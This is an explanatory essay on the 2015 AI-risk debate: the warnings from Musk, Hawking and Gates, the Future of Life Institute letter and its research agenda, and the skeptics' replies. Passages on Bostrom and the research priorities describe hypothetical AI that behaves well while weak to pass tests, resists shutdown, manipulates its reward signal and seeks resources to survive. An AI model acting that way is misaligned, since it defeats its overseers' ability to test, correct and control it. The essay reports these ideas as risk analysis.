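# AI Risk on Twitter in 2015: Open Letters, Celebrity Warnings and the Launch of OpenAI

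## How AI risk became a subject on Twitter

In 2015 the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity moved from specialist forums to the public, and much of it took place on Twitter. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, warned of disaster. Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, thought the warnings premature or mistaken. In December Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several others launched the research laboratory OpenAI to build the technology, although they feared it too. Many of the phrases people used in the debate that year dated from 2014, and several of the best known originated outside Twitter.

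### What fitted into a tweet

Twitter had roughly 300 million monthly users in 2015. Their posts, called tweets, were limited to 140 characters, enough for two or three short sentences, until Twitter doubled the limit on November 7, 2017. A tweet went to its author's followers, who could mark it as a favorite or retweet it to their own followers. A professor with two thousand followers therefore needed many retweets to reach as many people as someone with a million followers could reach directly.

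An argument about AI risk usually has several steps, and a 140-character tweet had room for about one. A writer could spread the steps over several tweets, but readers retweeted tweets singly, so people could see one step without the ones before and after it. Writers could also link to a longer text, such as the open letter on AI research that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, released in January 2015. A link took up the same few characters however long the text was.

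If links about AI fared like links to the news, most people who came across one on Twitter saw only the words beside it. *Social Clicks*, a study by researchers at Columbia University and Microsoft, tracked one month of Twitter links to five large news sites, including the BBC and The New York Times. Gizmodo Australia places that month in the summer of 2015, during the AI debate. The study counted 2.8 million shares, 75 billion potential views and 9.6 million clicks, or about one click for every 7,800 potential views. Its more famous figure, reported by Fortune (2016) and many other outlets, is that 59% of the shared links never received a click. StatsChat's *Read me first?* (2018) pointed out that this figure counts distinct articles, not shares, so it does not mean that 59% of the people who shared an article had not read it. The ratio of clicks to potential views is the better guide here,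 though potential views include followers who never looked at the tweet.

It is harder to tell whether brevity itself helped a message. *How Constraints Affect Content* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2018) compared tweets of about 140 characters from before Twitter raised its 140-character limit in 2017 with tweets of the same length from afterward. Under the old limit, people wrote more tersely, abbreviated more and dropped definite articles, and there were early signs that their tweets did somewhat better. Across all lengths, though, longer tweets did better than shorter ones. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2019) describes a later experiment in which paid workers cut 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters to nine shorter lengths while keeping the essential content. Other workers then guessed which version would get more retweets.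 Across 27,000 votes, cuts of 10% to 20% did best, and cuts beyond 30–40% gave no advantage.

That is evidence for trimming words, but it does not show that a slogan beats an argument, because the workers had to keep the content. The case for the slogan is simply that the argument did not fit in a tweet. The workers tended to keep verbs, negations and negative emotion, and were more willing to cut articles and adverbs, the class of words that includes "potentially" and "probably".

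### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Much of the debate's vocabulary came from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. He had written since 2002 about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), he asked whether such a risk could come from superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

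His argument begins with speed. Bostrom wrote the rate at which a machine's intelligence *I* grows as

dI/dt = D / R

where *D* is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and *R* is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. While human engineers do the work, *D* changes slowly. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, *D* rises with *I*. If *D* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thought an explosive rise fairly likely once machines got near the human level. Other writers used the term hard takeoff for a jump too fast for people to respond. A great deal hangs on *R*, which nobody had measured: if each improvement is enough harder than the last, growth slows down instead.

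Speed alone would do no harm, so Bostrom also had to explain what goals the machine might pursue. He held that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. He added that very different final goals call for the same means (instrumental convergence). A machine built to make paperclips and one built to calculate the digits of pi would both do better if they kept running, kept their goals unchanged and acquired more resources. This could put them in conflict with people, who use those resources and might switch the machines off. A machine that understood this would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behavior in tests would prove little about how it would behave later.

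Bostrom concluded that people had to learn to control such a machine before anyone built one. He did not say one was close. The expert surveys he cited put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040 at 50 percent.

News sites gave Bostrom's argument only a sentence. Digital Trends reported his view that machine intelligence could overtake human intelligence and "become the dominant force on Earth". This states his conclusion fairly but does not explain why that force would be hostile or careless, which is the claim that needs support.

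### The warnings of 2014

On May 1, 2014, the Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, though the headline named only Hawking. The others were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and coauthor of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used the science-fiction film *Transcendence* to discuss the risks of AI. They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. In the longer term, they argued, no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, an idea they credited to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends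 on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

The article's best-known phrase is "potentially our worst mistake in history", which the four authors used to describe dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. io9's headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our ‘Worst Mistake In History’*, applied the phrase to AI itself and named only Hawking. Someone who saw only that headline in a tweet would have thought Hawking had made a claim that he had not.

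Musk's interest was already public. In June he had talked to the broadcaster CNBC about his investments in AI companies and said, as The Conversation reported, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on". On August 3 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and called that "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do.)

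Musk's two tweets, 119 and 122 characters long, contained a book title, some advice, a comparison and a metaphor, but no argument for the warning. The reasons were in the book, which most Americans could not yet buy. East Idaho News, in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), gave the American release date as September 1. The tweets still drew thousands of retweets and favorites within days, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. News reports introduced changes even to messages this short. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both tweets exactly, but its headline referred to robots, which Musk had not mentioned. Digital Trends left the word "super" out of its quotation.

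Musk made the "demon" remark on October 24, 2014, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department, after someone in the audience asked what he thought of AI and whether he planned to enter the field. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* gives a transcript. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. Then he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, which "doesn't work out". He did not answer the question about his own plans, and fourteen months later he helped to launch OpenAI.

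Musk had offered a guess, qualified with "probably", but Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that he had warned "in no uncertain terms". The only practical proposal in Musk's answer was a call for regulation, which was much less likely to make a headline than the demon comparison.

Hawking's interview with the BBC, broadcast on December 2, began with a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to predict his next words. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He gave the same reason as Good, that a machine could redesign itself ever faster and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In the version from the news agency AFP, carried by Space Daily (2014),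 Hawking first said that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, then began the famous sentence with "But I think". The BBC's written article reports the praise separately and starts the quotation after those three words. The BBC also printed a reply from Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot. He believed that humans would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but would not rule out that a machine cleverer than people might destroy them.

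### What researchers have counted

Two of these warnings, Musk's in October and Hawking's in December, came in the last quarter of 2014. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when people began to associate AI with risk, and what kind of risk they meant. They applied a 1980s theory called the social amplification of risk, which holds that people respond to a hazard through what they hear from experts, journalists and acquaintances, who can strengthen or weaken the signal. The public's response can then have further effects, such as new rules or institutions. Neri and Cozman found that the image of AI risk on Twitter was mostly existential, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to experts taking public positions, as no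 disaster had set it off.

The term "experts" is loose here, since the two most prominent speakers of that quarter did not do AI research. ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* supports the timing. It reprints a later journalist's judgment that Musk's views "first went viral" after the MIT talk, which would mean the August tweets drew less attention. But timing cannot separate one speaker's effect from the other's, or from that of the open letter a few weeks later. That would require reconstructing who passed what to whom, which Neri and Cozman did not do.

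In the New York Times, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between January 1986 and May 2016, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz took over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million articles, and paid three workers to rate each one for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. The fear of losing control of AI more than tripled its share of AI articles between the 1980s and recent years, but it remained rare, with only 231 mentions in the whole period, fewer than eight a year. Some of those mentions may also be mislabeled, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if a single worker applied it. When they checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

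The two results are compatible. Neri and Cozman found that people who connected AI with risk had extinction in mind, while Fast and Horvitz found that such fears made up a small part of all the Times printed about AI. The Times's coverage of AI had also been increasing since late 2009, well before Musk or Hawking spoke up, so the subject was already getting more attention when the warnings of 2014 came.

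*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2018) is the study most directly about Twitter users. It compares general users who tweeted about AI with 9,851 accounts classed as experts from the wording of their profiles. Removing duplicates cut the general sample from 2.3 million tweets to 0.2 million, posted by 33,000 users. Software that counts emotional words found both groups more positive than negative. Manikonda and Kambhampati conclude that experts were the more negative group, but their own figures make this doubtful, because experts seem to have used more emotional words of both kinds. Experts scored 0.60 for negative emotion against 0.248 for general users, and 3.25 against 0.82 for positive emotion. The positive score was thus about five times the negative one among experts and about three times among general users.

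The study is at best indirect evidence about 2015. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), a longer account of it, reports that every tweet in the general sample dates from February 2017. Manikonda and Kambhampati collected these tweets using the hashtags #ai, #artificialintelligence, #machinelearning and #bigdata. People who use those hashtags are often advertising something, and the most common occupations in the sample were manager, entrepreneur and consultant. Musk's two tweets of August 2014 carry no hashtag, so this method would have missed them both. The sample does support the modest conclusion that two years after the warnings, professionals were having a large and cheerful conversation about AI that fear of extinction did not dominate.

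The result also depends on who counts as an expert. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), an earlier version of the study, used 30 "AI influencers" from an IBM list, including Musk, as its experts. Only 35% of the influencers' tweets got at least one retweet, against 63% for general users. With the 9,851 accounts as the experts, the order reversed, to 72% for experts and 69% for general users. One influencer's tweet drew 31,297 retweets, more than nine times as many as any general user's tweet. Averages describe the influencers' tweets badly because most got no retweets and a few got very many.

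No complete record of the 2015 debate exists. Users have deleted tweets and closed accounts, and profiles show only current follower counts. Researchers could for a time search all surviving tweets through a special academic service, but Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) noted that the service was due to end after Musk bought the company. The tweets still in circulation are mostly ones that journalists copied into articles or that people saved because they were striking, so famous authors and extreme lines are overrepresented. These tweets are good evidence of what a particular person wrote on a particular day, but not of what most users thought. Remarks first made outside Twitter, like Musk's about summoning the demon or the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, are easier to check because a recording or an interview often survives.

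## The case for concern in the open letter and the famous warnings

The best-known warnings about AI in 2014 came from people who did not build it. In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought some of them together with people who built AI, and a week later it released an open letter that members of both groups had signed.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from January 2 to 5 in San Juan. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the program and names about 80 people in the group photograph. Musk, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky attended. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. People building AI also came, including all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google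 had bought a year earlier, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped launch OpenAI that December. Other attendees included economists, lawyers and philosophers.

From the start, some of the people worried about AI were also building it. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee worked in AI, including Stuart Russell and the DeepMind founders. FLI, the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge provided the money and organizational support.

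FLI wanted AI builders to talk to one another and to experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. It kept journalists out and let nobody pass on a talk or remark without the speaker's permission, so that people would speak freely. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, explained that the fields were mixed because the research problems concern society as well as AI, so no single field can solve them. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples, such as how the law should assign blame when a self-driving car has an accident. The mixture also gave people worried about AI the public backing of people who built it, which they had largely lacked.

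Three of the four long sessions covered economics, law and ethics, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. The speakers at the fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level machines "during our lifetime" above 50%. They had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It also doesn't mean they thought such machines were close. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away according to most experts and surveys, and that it might take centuries.

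### The letter and its research document

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that the end of disease and poverty was not unthinkable. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence", and its closest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down.

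The letter's wording was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about much else. Russell, Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind the recent progress in machine learning. Several signatories publicly played down the danger, so a signature shows that someone favored research, but not that they feared extinction.

The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is a twelve-page list of questions that Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford drafted. The short-term questions start with the economy: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how this will affect wages, and whether a basic income or other policies could help. The section on law and ethics covers privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. It notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly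 40,000 traffic deaths in the United States each year, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The remaining short-term questions concern robustness, meaning that a system reliably behaves as people intend. The document divides robustness into four problems, which reappear in a harder form in its long-term half.

| Problem | Question | Near-term example | Long-term form |
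|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification | Proving anything about a system that keeps rewriting itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | Giving a system human values that nobody can write down in full |
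| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug | Containing a system that may itself behave harmfully |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | A self-driving car that hands control back to a person | Building a system that does not resist shutdown |

The case for concern depends most on the gap between verification and validity. A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a correct proof can still do harm, because the real world may not match φ or ψ may not capture what people wanted. A vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible has the second fault, since it can meet that requirement perfectly by picking up the same dirt over and over. A proof cannot rule out this kind of mistake because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable"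 to check ψ against.

The mistake is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a revised version of the document, explained why it could become serious in a capable system that works on its own. Such a system might manipulate its reward signal instead of doing the job. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, as Bostrom had argued. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible. Russell and colleagues thought work on corrigible systems looked feasible and suggested that AI might learn what people value by observing their behavior.

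"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the open letter, said that few researchers would confidently call the chance of machines surpassing people negligible, though it did not predict that this would happen. It noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong in this way, but not that experts usually are. The paper argued that a chance that is not negligible is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

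The insurance argument can be put as an inequality. Research that costs *C* is worth paying for if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause and *r* is the share of the chance that the research removes. If *L* is enormous, a small *p* is enough. But the comparison with insurance passes over *r*. A policy pays out if the house burns down, whereas research may fail, or may come too early to be of use. Insurers also know from experience how often houses burn, and nobody has such a record for *p*. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that useful work was possible in 2015, and the long list of specific problems was the drafters' evidence for that.

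Russell and colleagues were even more cautious in discussing the intelligence explosion, Good's idea of machines that keep improving themselves. They quoted a panel that AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, had convened in 2008–09. The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues rejected.

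### From Musk's tweets to the July grants

Musk announced the letter on Twitter on January 11, the day of its release. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* quotes the tweet: "World's top artificial intelligence developers sign open letter calling for AI safety research", followed by a link. He had about 1.44 million followers. The tweet was much closer to the letter than his 2014 remarks, which had mentioned a demon and nuclear weapons, and it attributed the call to the developers. If the link had performed like the average link to a large news site, fewer than 200 of his followers would have clicked it. The true number was probably higher, because people who followed Musk tended to care about technology.

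The number of signatures rose quickly. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated January 11, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. By January 18 more than 4,000 people had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015). Musk's tweet and the press coverage came at the same time, so nobody can tell how many signatures each produced. Russell and colleagues gave the total as over 8,000 in 2016. FLI's page now shows 11,251 at the top and still has "over 8,000" further down. It also gives the publication date as October 28, 2015, more than nine months too late.

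News reports were less restrained than the tweet. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as "warning of a robot uprising". Latin Post credited the letter to Musk and Hawking, who had only signed it, and put the word "dangers" in its headline, although it called the letter conservative in the article. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, found few serious reviews of the research document in the press.

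Reporters who wrote about an uprising misdescribed the letter, but they were right that some of the people behind it feared a catastrophe. FLI's stated mission was to reduce existential risks, and its Twitter handle, @FLIxrisk, included the usual abbreviation of that term. Some of the most famous signatories had talked about the end of humanity just weeks before the letter.

On January 15 Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Business Insider (2015) reported his tweet, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I", a pun on "eye" and the I in AI. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his more sober explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. The letter thus let Musk present his own worry as support for the experts.

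The gift produced even wilder headlines than the letter. The Christian Science Monitor ran *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page carried one about Musk keeping AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The research this money funded was far more ordinary. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) reported on July 1 that 37 research groups would share $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. One group studied who should be liable when autonomous machines injure people or damage property. Another worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, so that people could find out, for example, that a profitable trading program was breaking the law. Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, compared AI research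 to a nuclear power plant, where some engineers make the reactor more efficient and others make sure it does not blow up. He said most AI money went to the first kind of work. *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence* (Crowe, 2015) reported that most of the $7 million came from Musk's gift and that the grants ran for three years.

### Gates and Hawking on Reddit

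The letter did not give reasons for fearing superintelligence. Two of the year's most quoted statements on that subject came from Reddit question-and-answer sessions known as AMAs ("ask me anything"). Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates held his on January 28, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it.

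Gates ignored the part of the question about encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", he wrote in his answer, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints in full. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well", and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to cause concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

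In his answer, Gates gave a rough timetable and said whose side he was on, but he did not explain what might go wrong. He did not mention robots either, although The New Daily headlined its report *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015). In the same session he talked happily about a Microsoft project that would use AI to help people remember things and decide what to pay attention to. Some reports presented him as at odds with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research, who had signed the letter and sounded calmer. According to *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015), Horvitz called the disagreement overblown.

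Hawking's AMA opened for questions on July 27, and his answers appeared on October 8 (UPI, 2015). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers on AI, which explain far more than the famous sentence he had given the BBC. A teacher of AI asked about what he called "The Terminator Conversation", in which he told students that the real danger was unpredictable behavior in complex code, and that the software had no motives or evil morality. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the issue. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he replied. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project, with humanity in the place of the ants.

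Hawking worried about a program that succeeds at the wrong thing, so that making it more capable makes it more dangerous. This differs from both the "evil robots" story and the teacher's worry about a program that fails in some unforeseen case. The Independent put "could wipe out humanity" in its headline. The article included the point about competence, but it spoke of computers killing people "by accident", which is not quite what happens to the ants in Hawking's analogy.

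A biologist raised the better objection that living things compete for resources because evolution selected them for it, but nobody has to give a machine such drives. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goal. He then cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Russell and colleagues were less sure, and treated the conditions under which gathering resources is the best strategy as a matter for research. Those conditions matter a good deal because the ant analogy implies danger to people only if an AI needs resources they depend on.

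Hawking's answers and Tegmark's essay together give the best short version of the case for concern in 2015. Each man repeated a point from the 2014 article, either that no law of physics rules out machines smarter than humans or that such machines could improve themselves. Tegmark added that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so a smarter machine might control humans. Nobody knows when such a machine might arrive, and Hawking told readers to distrust anyone who was certain that it would or wouldn't come in their lifetime. But learning how to make one safe might take decades, so he wanted the research to begin at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

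The argument for starting early does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon, and some people who built AI accepted it. At a symposium in December, Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized," according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015). He thought it responsible to prepare for such a large change as far as possible in advance.

The famous people who warned about AI were less independent of one another than they appear. Hawking sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and Tegmark, its president, had used the same example of a dam and an anthill, including the words "too bad for the ants", earlier in the year. Gates cited Musk, and Musk cited the researchers whose signatures FLI had collected. Their agreement shows that the argument persuaded several intelligent people, but not that each of them reached it separately.

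Besides superintelligence, Hawking worried about who would get the wealth that machines produce. When someone asked him about unemployment, he answered that everyone could live a life of leisure if people shared this wealth, but most people could end up poor if the machines' owners successfully opposed sharing it. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

### Stronger demands

On July 27, the day Hawking's AMA opened, FLI published a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) quotes the letter's example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a set description. The signatories thought such weapons were years away, not decades, and feared that they would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. This letter is easy to confuse with the January one because FLI organized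 both, and Musk, Hawking and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed both. But the July letter was about weapons that are dangerous because they do what their owners want, while the January letter was about AI that might not. The January research document had only asked whether a ban would be practical to define and enforce.

FLI later called for restrictions on general AI as well, not only research. Its 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the online profile *Max Tegmark*. Its 2025 statement demanded a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely.

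In 2023 Gates dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, Fortune (2023) reported. He had not changed his mind about extinction by September 2026, judging by The News International's *AI won't wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026). Yet that same month he called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", according to Osmonbekov's *'A billion deaths'* (2026). InternetUA's *Три роки до точки неповернення* (2026), citing The Observer, reported that in October he said control of AI would become a critical problem within three or four years. In 2015 he had expected to have decades.

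## The skeptics' case and the replies to it

The best-known reply to Musk, Hawking and Gates came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had previously taught machine learning at Stanford and helped create the Google Brain research project. He said that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison was part of a longer argument, and other skeptics had different reasons for thinking the warnings premature or mistaken.

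### Overpopulation on Mars

In an interview with the news site Fusion, Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonize Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overpopulation could then become a pressing problem there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not yet know how to do anything useful about it. The interview is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Siegel (2015) linked to it on the robotics site Robohub on February 27, 2015.

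Ng's later versions were shorter. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng said at a conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In a Quora answer, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he referred to an "evil superintelligence" instead of robots and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" By March 2017 the phrase was "evil AI killer robots", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Ng had already called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown before the Fusion interview, in an email to Garling (2015), who printed it on February 2 in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*.

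The 2016 sentence is 81 characters long, short enough for a tweet. It leaves out Ng's admission that the problem might one day be real and his reason for waiting. Ng had been explaining how he chose to spend his time, but the short version just makes the worry sound silly. He still held the milder view when he said it. At the same conference he conceded that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and said he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

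Ng saw no realistic path by which the software he knew could "turn evil". Computers were becoming more intelligent, for example at recognizing speech, but most people he talked to did not think this was leading to sentience or consciousness. He also thought that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that English-to-Chinese translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the world, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. He concluded that human learning must work very differently.

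The translation example is good evidence that programs in 2015 learned less from each sentence than people did. It is weak evidence about how long that would matter, because programs might catch up by reading even more, or somebody might find a better method. Ng acknowledged on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and nobody could predict when one would come, which is hard to reconcile with a wait of hundreds of years.

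He thought jobs were the more immediate problem. He told Garling that the United States had 3.5 million truck drivers and that self-driving vehicles might affect their work. He argued that talk of killer robots distracted government and business leaders from this problem, and he complained on Quora that it was already making them spend resources on "a phantom". But the two concerns hardly competed in 2015. The research document attached to the open letter listed jobs and wages first among its short-term questions, and the grants that followed Musk's gift totaled only $7 million.

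### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had answered Musk and Hawking in December 2014. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his central claim, that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that expecting AI to start pursuing its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. A longer copy of the essay, *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), addresses the obvious exceptions. Computer viruses act on their own and can be frightening, but they are not intelligent. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was intelligent in a narrow way but had "zero autonomy". Etzioni also pointed out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test, and warned that unjustified fear might hold back advances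 that would save lives.

Etzioni was right that the two properties are distinct. But a virus and a quiz program only show that programmers had not yet combined them, and they had an obvious commercial reason to try, since a program that can finish a long job unsupervised is worth more than one that needs constant instructions. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection in May 2015, complaining that a recent article had quoted an expert who played down superintelligence because smart computers would not create their own goals. Anyone who had read Bostrom, he wrote, would know that this was exactly the problem. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous because it sticks to the goal people gave it.

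Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, agreed with Etzioni about autonomy but relied more on an engineering argument. He thought human-level AI so difficult that superintelligence was not worth worrying about for the foreseeable future, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that a disaster would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to switch it off. The strength of this argument depends on how careful the builders are, which depends partly on their companies and deadlines.

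Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine-learning laboratory in Montreal, told Popular Science he worried that the warnings might put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed them might attack researchers.

### Malice and lead time

Several of these arguments were directed at the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on people. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called such predictions "simply not realistic", though he took seriously the risk that trading programs could crash the economy or that power grids could shut down. Musk's talk of demons and the headlines about robot uprisings had encouraged this kind of reply, but Bostrom and Russell had described a different risk.

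Russell explained the difference most clearly in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They argued that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". It comes from releasing an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because they may specify them badly and be unable to undo the result. Such a program does not have to be sentient, so if Russell was right, Ng's distinction between intelligence and sentience was true but did not remove the risk.

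Within weeks, readers of the discussion site LessWrong made the same point about the Mars interview. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter wrote that AIs do not turn evil, and another wrote that the trouble comes when their programming departs from their programmers' values. A third defended Ng, writing that he had said only that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, and that this seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into it.

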